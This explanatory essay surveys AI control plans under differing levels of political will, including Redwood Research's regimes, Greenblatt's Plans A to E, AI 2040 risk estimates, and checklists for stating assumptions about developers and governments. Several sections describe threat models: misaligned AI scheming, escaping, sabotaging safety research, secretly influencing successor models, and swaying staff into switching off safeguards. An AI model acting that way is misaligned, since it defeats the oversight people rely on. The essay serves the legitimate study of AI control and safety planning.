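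Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the US lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could agree there on what counts as an AI incident without either country slowing its AI development.

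## Plans for different levels of willingness

If the United States and China do not agree to slow down, each AI company will have to carry out control with whatever time and money it is willing to give up, which may be a lot at some companies and almost nothing at others. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have sorted the possibilities by how much the people in charge are willing to give up, and tried to work out what would help in each case.

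### Four kinds of developer

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Shlegeris described four "regimes". The most cautious is the safety case regime, in which developers follow a standard that would keep the overall risk from AI minimal if everyone met it. He usually takes this to mean that a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance even if the AI tries hard to get around the safety measures.

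Suppose a model can escape only if it tries hard, and that such attempts succeed 5% of the time. The overall chance of escape stays below 1% only if the chance that the model tries is below 20%. A developer that thought scheming was more likely than that would need stronger measures, which push the success rate below 5%. It would also need very good tests. Redwood Research thinks a developer's own tests probably understate the chance that control fails. Shlegeris doubts that developers will hold themselves to this standard while they compete, though he finds it useful to imagine one that does.

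In the second regime, a rushed reasonable developer wants to be safe but is in too much of a hurry to work carefully or err on the side of caution. In the third, a rushed unreasonable developer makes little effort and is bad at what it does attempt.

In the fourth regime, existential war, a developer is fighting an enemy and considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover. It should then accept much more risk from its own AI. For example, it should not run a monitor that lowers the chance of takeover by three percentage points if the delay it causes raises the chance of defeat by four. Leaders would also drop this monitor if they wrongly believed they were in such a war, so a government's exaggerated fear of a rival could lead it to remove safeguards.

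### Five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranged the possibilities as five plans, from the most political will to the least. More will buys more time for safety work, and the time available affects what control is for:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What control is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Containing AI systems for years while they help researchers solve alignment |
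| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | The same, on a shorter schedule |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Getting enough safety work out of untrusted AI to prepare a quick handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Little or none | Limiting the damage cheaply and getting some safety research out of the models |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Hardly anyone runs it, so the priority is to increase political will |

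Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. His 2026 estimates are about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D. By these newer estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove a little under three fifths of the risk, down from more than four fifths.

He was also one of the six authors of *AI 2040*, which keeps Plans A to D with somewhat different definitions. Eli Lifland, another of the six, compared the plans on the assumption that somebody attempts each one from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports Lifland's median estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening:

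| Plan | Chance of AI takeover | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 28% | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | 50% | 2 to 3 years | 8–15% |
| C+: US regulation without sabotage | 55% | About 1.5 years | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead | 60% | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
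| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | About 1 year | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. He puts the risk under Plan D at 75%, while his colleague Greenblatt puts it at 45%. Both think Plan A is far safer than Plan D. That agreement is more useful than the exact numbers, but they wrote the scenario together and may share the same mistakes.

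Lifland estimates that the chance of takeover is 15 percentage points lower under Plan C than under Plan D, a surprisingly large gap given that the period in which AI becomes dangerous is only about five weeks longer. The extra weeks could hardly explain the gap alone. Most of it presumably comes from company leaders who want to use the time well and would also spend more on safety during the rest of the year.

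Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D, mainly by working with the staff and leaders of AI companies. Critics object that this treats political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. The table allows a rough comparison. Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening. Control measures that need few resources and reduce its risk from 75% to 70% would lower the overall chance of takeover by two percentage points. Advocates could achieve nearly the same reduction by shifting four percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Neither task is obviously easier, which is a reason for some people to work on each.

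Plan D is the most likely of the five plans in the table. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D.

### Ten worried people in a careless company

For Plan D, Shlegeris imagines a company where ten employees are seriously concerned about misalignment. The company talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take scheming seriously. Like many start-ups, it lets people pursue projects without asking much permission, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little influence, and they can continue only as long as the company finds it easier to put up with them than to fire them.

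The ten team members could collect evidence of danger to try to change their managers' minds. They could also run control measures, or do alignment research aimed at a model people could hand work to with as little worry as possible. Shlegeris is most interested in the control measures. Because the team has a small budget and no authority, these must use little computing power and require almost nothing from anyone else. If a measure makes another team's work harder, the company will remove it. The team can still build something complicated if it handles all the complications itself, which Shlegeris thinks is possible with many control techniques.

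How outsiders should help depends on how far ahead the careless company is. If it has a clear lead, more responsible companies behind it might do more good by developing safety techniques that the leader can easily adopt than by making their own models safer. If several companies are level, the ten insiders should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave general safety research to people elsewhere. In both cases, Shlegeris expects many more concerned people outside the company than inside it. A long lead does not protect against catastrophe here, because the company does not want to use the extra time for safety.

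### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter who had argued for that figure explained that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would be entitled to roughly 1%. The commenter said they might get more because some of their requests would be reasonable for several purposes, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give forecasts and advice.

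Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started at 1% but thought the ten people's share of computing power would be smaller, perhaps 0.3%. Teams that make models more capable need more computing power than other teams, and the company would presumably value the ten people's projects less than its main work. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team. That promise was for 20% of the computing power the company then had, spread over four years, and by the commenter's account OpenAI later withdrew it.

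Shah doesn't think the dispute matters much, because people can do useful safety research with 0.3% of a company's computing power. That is fair for research, but monitoring has to grow with the amount of work the models do. Suppose monitoring everything takes 20% of the company's computing power, the overhead reported for OpenAI's new system. A team with 3% could then monitor 15% of the activity, one with 1% could monitor 5%, and one with 0.3% could monitor only 1.5%. The team could use monitors that need less computing power and focus on the riskiest activity, but at 0.3% it would still miss most of what the models did.

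### Whether any useful measure leaves other people alone

Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder. Companies build complicated systems and move on once those systems barely work, so any change risks breaking something. Even a team that changes nothing has to bother colleagues to find out how their systems work.

A defender of the scenario replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on internal deployments. Shah accepted one example of such work, which was that the ten could review the activity of the company's internal models after the fact. This would disturb few people, and the ten could make it more welcome by adding analyses that the company wanted anyway.

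That concession covers only part of what control requires. Shah and Flynn's own plan for Google DeepMind would also block high-risk actions before they take effect. Blocking them would interrupt people's work, so the ten could probably get permission to look for small mistakes but not to stop the most dangerous actions. They might still discover from the records that a model is scheming and use that to argue for stronger measures.

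Other commenters thought the ten might not get that far. The company might keep information from them, prevent them from publishing evidence of danger, stop hiring people who share their concerns because such people cause trouble, or move its most advanced work into a small secret group. At least some of the ten would need to be unusually good at office politics, and Shah doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much.

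The scenario is also relevant to whether concerned staff should resign. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. One former OpenAI employee replied that he had left largely because he did not trust the company's leaders, and that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly for show. If he is right, ten people could stay for years and win most of their arguments without reducing the risk much.

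Shlegeris has said that about 40 measures, none of which seems especially hard, would probably deal with much of the problem, but that he has since become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. A rating by SaferAI also suggests that companies do less than they could. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35%, while a company that combined the best practices found across the industry would score 59%.

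If companies already know what to do, persuading them to accept a larger burden may help more than making each measure less burdensome. But the ten employees could not get their company to accept more by threatening to quit, as more valued employees might, because it would be glad to see them leave.

### When a leading company should spend its lead

Plan C needs a company whose leaders are prepared to slow down. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who started the AI 2040 project, drafted a roadmap for such a company in 2026 and described it as very rough research notes. They assume that:

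- a responsible company is in the lead;
- a rival will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops;
- its leaders will accept great sacrifices, such as a slowdown of several months;
- the leaders still prefer to go ahead, and will accept a large chance of AI takeover to improve their chance of winning.

The roadmap would also suit a US government willing to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China or sabotaging Chinese projects. Larsen and Greenblatt do not expect any company to behave this sensibly, and they think a misaligned takeover might be the most likely outcome even if one did.

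A company with a few months' lead over its rivals has to decide when to use that time. Larsen and Greenblatt would have it keep developing stronger models until an AI was capable enough to manage further AI development if people could trust it. The company would then pause and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It would save the rest for after it handed development over, because the AI would also need time to work safely before rivals caught up.

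They recommend waiting because more capable AI can do more of the safety research. In an invented example, a company has a six-month lead and keeps one month in reserve, leaving five months for a pause. It gets ten months' worth of work if it pauses when AI doubles the speed of safety research, and 50 months' worth if it waits until AI makes research ten times as fast. By waiting, researchers could also study the powerful models they are worried about instead of weaker substitutes.

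Waiting is worthwhile only if the control measures work until the pause begins. Larsen and Greenblatt seem to assume that good measures would keep the risk before the pause low compared with the risk afterwards. If the measures fail before the pause, the company will have built the dangerous model without having used any of its lead to prepare for it.

Slowing down earlier would make sense in some circumstances. A company with a long lead would have time to pause twice. A company might also slow down early if its security was poor and Chinese developers were advancing mainly by using stolen American models. Its slowdown would then slow China too, so it would lose little of its lead.

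### The most capable AI that a company can control

The roadmap includes a limit on how far control can go, which Larsen and Greenblatt call maximum controllable AI. Above this level, either the model can defeat the control measures, or the measures require more resources than the model's useful work justifies.

The second part of the definition depends on the company as well as the technology. Suppose control reduces the useful work of one model by 30% and that of its stronger successor by 80%. A company that would give up at most half has to stop at the first model. A company willing to give up 80% could use the successor and still control it. Political will therefore affects how powerful an AI a company can safely use, until it builds one that no measure can contain.

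If this limit is higher than the level of AI needed for handoff, the company can keep that AI under control while researchers try to make it trustworthy. If the limit is lower, the company has to either stop at weaker AI that can help less or go on without reliable control. Larsen and Greenblatt would accept some risk of losing control in the second case, because they think a rushed handoff is more dangerous. Nobody has measured either risk, and a company that wanted to keep its lead would find it easy to agree with them.

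Using control on models more capable than the handoff level would probably not help much. People have to understand the AI's research well enough to know that it is right, and the time this takes would limit the pace of research even with a more capable model.

Larsen and Greenblatt worry most about a misaligned AI secretly influencing its successors. Their second concern is that it will sabotage safety research, and their third is that it will gain so much influence over people in the company that they switch off its safeguards. They rank escape fourth because most of the computing power an AI would want is already inside the leading company. Shlegeris's standard for the safety case regime counts only escapes, so a company could meet it even if a model secretly influenced its successor without escaping.

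### Handing over to AI

After a full handoff, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. People would no longer be able to correct the systems' mistakes, so Larsen and Greenblatt want a model that behaves well and is also wise and competent enough to make each generation of AI more trustworthy than the last.

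Control is useful mainly as preparation for this. It lets the company get safety research from AI it doesn't yet trust. Researchers could use that help to find ways of preventing scheming, partly by studying models they have deliberately made to misbehave. Once they were confident that a model was not scheming, they could use tests to predict its later behaviour much more reliably.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that people and AI working together would reach the right answers about alignment. thezvi quotes him as saying that an honest answer would probably be to back off from superintelligence, and that people are unlikely to listen. He was criticising Plan A, which allows the work about a decade. His objection applies more strongly to Plan C, under which a company would have only months to notice an error and rivals would overtake it if it stopped for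 longer.

Larsen and Greenblatt expect real companies to build dangerously capable models too quickly, then wait too long to hand over to AI because they want to keep people involved. They expect employees to lose track of what AI is doing as it gets faster, so that the company hands over without ever deciding to. They think a planned handoff would be safer. But a formal decision that AI is trustworthy could also be wrong, and a company losing its lead would be tempted to make that decision early.

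Competition continues after the handoff. The leader's AI could offer its alignment methods to rival developers, but if aligned AI is slower or more expensive to build, a rival in a hurry will not use them. The leader then has to either stay ahead while putting more effort into safety than its rivals, or persuade governments to restrict those rivals.

Instead of handing over, a company could stop developing stronger models, put everything into safety research and let a rival overtake it, hoping that whoever went ahead would use the results. Larsen and Greenblatt think this may look obviously right in hindsight, but that a chief executive would be very unlikely to agree to it. Another possibility is to enhance human minds, for instance by copying a brain into a computer. They very tentatively estimate that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and enormous investment, far longer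 than the lead in Plan C.

AI 2040 describes Plan C as better than Plan D but still bad. Hamamoto describes an episode in which the leading US company reluctantly pauses, competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. That is a much larger share than the ten employees of Plan D could hope for. AI 2040 says it would probably still not be enough, because the safety teams would be small, rushed and too confident in their own work.

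### How long leads really are

Plan C depends on a lead of 1 to 12 months, and recent leads have been near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the top position on its capability index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company with a seven-week lead that saved a fifth of it for the time after handoff could pause for about five and a half weeks, slightly less than Anthropic's winter delay.

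These figures come from models that companies have released, so they don't show exactly how far ahead any company is. Suppose two companies are always equally advanced, and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other. If each release beats the one before it, they will take turns leading for seven weeks, even though neither could stop work for even a day without falling behind.

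Release dates can also hide a long lead. A company may use its best model internally for months or shelve its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A cautious company that tests its models longer before release will seem further behind than it is. And a model can narrowly overtake another on a general index without being any better at AI research, the ability that matters most for Plan C.

Leads may also not last as long in future as they have in the past. If a rival's research becomes three times as fast because AI does much of the work, the rival can close a three-month gap in one month. The leader's research would speed up too, but that does not help once the leader has paused.

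A company considering Plan C would therefore need to know how advanced its rivals' unreleased models were, which rivals usually keep secret. A commenter on Shlegeris's scenario suggested that companies find a way to prove how far ahead they are without revealing anything that would help others catch up. They could combine this with binding promises to give way to any company that proved it was far enough ahead.

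Such proof would matter for Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead. If leads among highly capable models are as short as those on Epoch's index, that promise might seldom require a delay.

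## How to state assumptions about actors when judging a plan

The value of most AI control plans depends on the position of the company carrying them out. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how far ahead it is. Two people can agree on everything technical about a plan and still disagree about whether it is good, because they have different companies in mind.

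Suppose a developer plans to monitor all internal use of its models and to study each new model for six weeks before letting it do research. Anna and Ben agree that the monitoring would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and that the six-week wait would cut it further, to 5%. Anna pictures a careful company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and has time for the wait, so she expects a risk of 5%. Ben pictures a company that is a month behind and desperate to catch up. He expects its executives to drop the wait and monitor only half of all activity, which leaves a risk of about 9%. More tests of the monitor would not settle the argument, because they already agree about how well it works.

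People judging a plan would do better to compare their assumptions about who will act, what those people want, what they know and what they can do.

### Recommendations, forecasts and conditional claims

A claim about developers and control can be a recommendation, a forecast or a conditional claim, and different evidence counts against each:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
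|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Developers should monitor all internal use of their models | A better use for the same money |
| Forecast | Most frontier developers will monitor all internal use by the end of 2027 | Developers' budgets and past behaviour |
| Conditional claim | If a developer monitors all internal use, it will catch most attempts at sabotage | Tests in which sabotage gets through |

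The AI Futures Project has published a long forecast, *AI 2027*, and a long recommendation, *AI 2040*. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* was his team's best guess at every point about what would happen next, whereas *AI 2040* "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend that they do".

The scenario does not forecast that Trump and Xi will sign such a deal, so the objection that they never would does not contradict it. Lifland's 28% estimate is the chance of takeover if a verified slowdown happens, and it could be right even if the slowdown had no chance of happening. The objection still matters to anyone deciding how to spend the next year, because a good plan has no effect if nobody adopts it.

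A forecast can also change while the recommendation stays the same. Kokotajlo's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, said that after the Hugging Face break-in Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo still advised governments to follow Plan A.

A control measure can sound better than it is when a reader mistakes a conditional claim for a forecast. For example, "This monitor cuts the risk from scheming models by half" usually means that it would do so if a developer ran it properly, but a reader may take it as a forecast of what will happen at real companies.

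### A checklist

Most disagreements like Anna and Ben's come down to seven questions. A vague answer lets each reader fill in a different company or government, so the table gives an invented answer to each that somebody could check:

| Question | Vague answer | Answer that somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads, and by how much? | A responsible company is ahead | The most careful developer is three months ahead in AI research ability, counting unreleased models |
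| What will its leaders pay? | They take safety seriously | A 5% slowdown all year, and one pause of up to six weeks |
| How will rivals respond? | They will follow its example | The nearest rival will continue at full speed |
| What do governments know, want and have the power to compel? | The government supports safety | Officials hear of incidents within three days, want early access for the military, and need a new law to stop a training run |
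| Who checks? | There is independent oversight | Outside evaluators test the monitoring twice a year and publish the results |
| Up to what capability does the plan hold? | It covers advanced AI | Until red teams defeat the control measures more than once in 20 attempts |
| What happens if an assumption fails? | The company will reconsider | If the lead falls below one month, the company skips the pause, keeps the monitoring and tells the government |

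These assumptions depend on one another. Leaders who would accept a six-week pause with a three-month lead may refuse any pause with a one-month lead, so a plan should state what sacrifices leaders would accept in each case.

The question about capability is especially important for control because Redwood Research concedes that control will fail against sufficiently powerful models. A control plan is incomplete if it doesn't state the capability level above which it is not expected to work, however well its measures work today.

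The answer to the last question should include a warning sign as well as a fallback, because a fallback is useless if nobody can detect the failed assumption in time. For example, a company that plans to skip its pause if its lead gets too short may not find out that this has happened until a rival releases a better model.

### Nearcasting and the company called Magma

Holden Karnofsky's method of nearcasting, introduced in 2022, sets many of these assumptions in advance. It involves working out what people should do if transformative AI (AI that could speed up science enormously) arrived in a world much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, such as estimating who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the actual result.

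His nearcast is about Magma, an imaginary AI company borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They can also delay deploying a system for 6 to 24 months without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Joshua Clymer later used a company of the same name in his own plan for extreme AI risks.

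Karnofsky suggests that Magma may have so much time because it is far ahead or because its closest competitors are as cautious as it is. The difference matters for a control plan. A company that is far ahead could lose its extra time if somebody stole its model, so it should spend heavily on security. A company with cautious competitors could lose the time if one of them changed its mind, so it should put more effort into ways for the companies to check on each other.

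Karnofsky gives the delay as a number, so people can compare it with later evidence. Even six months is nearly four times the seven weeks that a typical leader stayed on top of Epoch AI's index. The index does not measure real lead times exactly, but a company with a seven-week lead could not follow advice that takes Magma six months to carry out.

Karnofsky imagines that AI arrives soon partly because this is easier to picture than a distant arrival. Thinking ahead would help most in that case, because people would have the least time to react. Repeating the exercise every few years could also show which advice held up as the world changed. He admits that the change will probably be less sudden than in his scenario, and that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures. One reader thought the name "nearcast" claimed too much, because election and weather nowcasts have a record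 of success and nearcasts do not.

### Comparing several futures

A plan that suits Magma might fail at a company with less time, so it helps to try a plan in more than one future. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four:

- Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
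- US National Project, in which the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide.
- Light-Touch, in which private companies continue with little regulation, much as they do now.
- Threat of Sabotage, in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it.

The MIRI team rates each future for four dangers, including "lock-in", meaning that the world gets stuck with something harmful such as a global dictatorship:

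| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements, and they are conditional. The low rating for loss of control under a halt assumes that countries achieve the halt. The team lists the difficulty of achieving it separately, as a drawback. Someone who read the table as a forecast might conclude that aiming for a halt is safe, but a halt that collapsed could leave the world in one of the situations described in the other three rows.

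The agenda is more useful for its account of what each future requires. In the Threat of Sabotage future, AI projects need security strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the technology, but weak enough for rival countries to see their progress and interfere with it. A control plan that depends on keeping foreign states out therefore cannot also rely on the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

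A US National Project could fail in seven ways. The country might lose its lead, let dangerous AI spread, start a war, run into technical limits, build a misaligned AI, fail to turn its AI into a decisive advantage, or suffer a political failure such as a seizure of power. If the project had an 80% chance of avoiding each failure, and the seven were independent, its chance of avoiding them all would be about 21%. At 90% each, it would be just under 50%. The odds would be better if the failures tended to happen together, but a plan with this many necessary conditions needs a fallback. The MIRI team suggests that a project that found its strategy too dangerous could instead design the technology needed to enforce a halt.

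Officials can test their policies against the five futures described in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The futures differ in how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate. In Augmented Growth, international standards keep most AI systems secure. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety as they race. A control plan that relied on international standards could therefore work in Augmented Growth but fail in Take-Off.

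The Government Office for Science leaves anything the UK government might do out of its five futures, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. It also doesn't say how likely each future is. Working in four of the five doesn't mean a plan has an 80% chance of working, because the fifth could be likelier than the other four combined.

### Writing out what happens next

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a way to test a single plan in much more detail. A writer tries to produce a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

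One example is a law that would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the story, a US company is using a model to speed up its research 50-fold but isn't sure the model is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company might lose control of the model if it continues, but it will give up its lead if it shuts the model down. The law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to help with this decision.

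A supporter of the law could reply that it was meant to solve only part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts that and suggests a different test for modest policies. The supporter should imagine a situation in which the policy would make a difference, then ask how likely it is and how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to reach it. The same test should apply to control measures that require few resources.

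Scenario scrutiny can also improve a control plan. Suppose a company plans to shut down any model it catches scheming, and it catches one in March, when a rival is two months behind. Its researchers return to an older model, which slows their work. By May the rival has caught up, perhaps with a model that is also scheming, and the company's executives want their best model back. The plan does not cover any of this. Under a better plan, the company would have an older, more trusted model ready, give the evidence to the rival and the government immediately, and decide in advance who may approve a restart.

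The AI Futures Project found a gap in its work this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause early in the story, then realised that much of the technology for verifying the deal did not yet exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

The method's biggest weakness is that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. People think an event is more likely if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. But adding details can never make a story more likely. "A company catches a model scheming" is at least as likely as "a company catches a model scheming in March and shuts it down". The AI Futures Project recommends having outsiders review the story and writing several stories that start from different conditions.

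Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and run war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He told Lawfare that Japanese commanders did this before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The person playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and used it to destroy the Japanese one. By Kokotajlo's account, the commanders dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and despite the commanders' carefully written plan, the real battle went much like the game.

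### Weighing the risk in each world

People need to say how likely each future is, as well as describe it carefully, because the overall risk is the risk in each future multiplied by its probability, added up over all the futures.

Greenblatt's 2025 risk estimates for Plan A (a strong international agreement), Plan D (a small team with little support) and Plan E (almost no effort) can serve as an example. To keep the sum short, suppose that these three are the only possible worlds. The chances of being in each are invented:

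| Plan | Risk in that world | Chance, first case | Adds to total | Chance, second case | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 10% | 0.7% | 20% | 1.4% |
| D | 45% | 60% | 27.0% | 60% | 27.0% |
| E | 75% | 30% | 22.5% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 43.4% |

In the second case, Plan A is ten percentage points more likely and Plan E ten points less likely. The total risk falls by 6.8 points, although the risk under each plan is unchanged. If the ten points had come from Plan D instead, the total would have fallen by only 3.8 points.

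Suppose that researchers make one of the worlds safer. Halving the risk under Plan A lowers the total by about a third of a percentage point, because that world is unlikely and already fairly safe. Cutting the risk under Plan D from 45% to 42% lowers the total by 1.8 points, about five times as much, even though halving a risk sounds like the greater achievement. Anyone who says that a measure reduces risk in one world should therefore also say how likely they think that world is.

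A safety measure can also change how likely each scenario is. Suppose the improvement to Plan D makes leaders feel safer, so that an international agreement becomes five percentage points less likely and Plan D five points more likely. The total is then 50.15%, almost the same as at the start. This resembles Wei Dai's worry that solving the obvious safety problems could remove a reason to wait. Nobody knows whether leaders would react this strongly, but a plan's author should say what reaction they expect.

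The probabilities and the risks must refer to the same scenarios. For example, Kokotajlo's 18% for Plan A does not belong in this table, because *AI 2040* defines its plans somewhat differently than Greenblatt does.

### Putting governments into the plan

Plans that focus on a developer can easily leave out governments. The MIRI team wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it had not seen a credible story in which light regulation lasts, because governments will become more involved as AI matters more to their militaries and economies. For example, a control plan based only on what Anthropic's executives intended would not have accounted for the government order that took Fable 5 offline.

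Even a plan built around governments can leave out something they might do. One reader complained that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies in *AI 2040*. The reader argued that if AI dominated an election, the candidate with the simplest answer would win, and that a takeover is simpler than negotiating with China. The government may prefer soft nationalization to a full takeover, but planners should state which they expect.

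The opposite mistake is to include a government but treat it as a single rational actor. A reader of the scenario scrutiny post objected that the question about equilibrium "goes out the window" with leaders such as Trump, pointing to his tariffs and inconsistent export controls. The reader argued that a country should count as a rational actor only if it has reliably behaved like one. The AI Futures Project had partly allowed for this, noting that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate and that a writer who expects this should explain why. A reply on the project's site added that a plan can reasonably depend on a president behaving irrationally if it explains why he probably will.

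Assumptions about a government are more useful when they name a specific office, what it wants, and what it can order under existing law, because a government's many offices want different things. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models while the Pentagon continued to treat the company as a supply chain risk. Both "the government will support careful developers" and "the government will oppose them" would have been poor assumptions for that period.

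People outside government and the AI companies can't verify all of this. The MIRI team's agenda contains about 400 research questions and marks those that officials or AI developers are best placed to answer, such as how well companies protect their models from theft. Someone writing a control plan could mark its assumptions the same way, so that officials and developers know which ones to confirm or correct.
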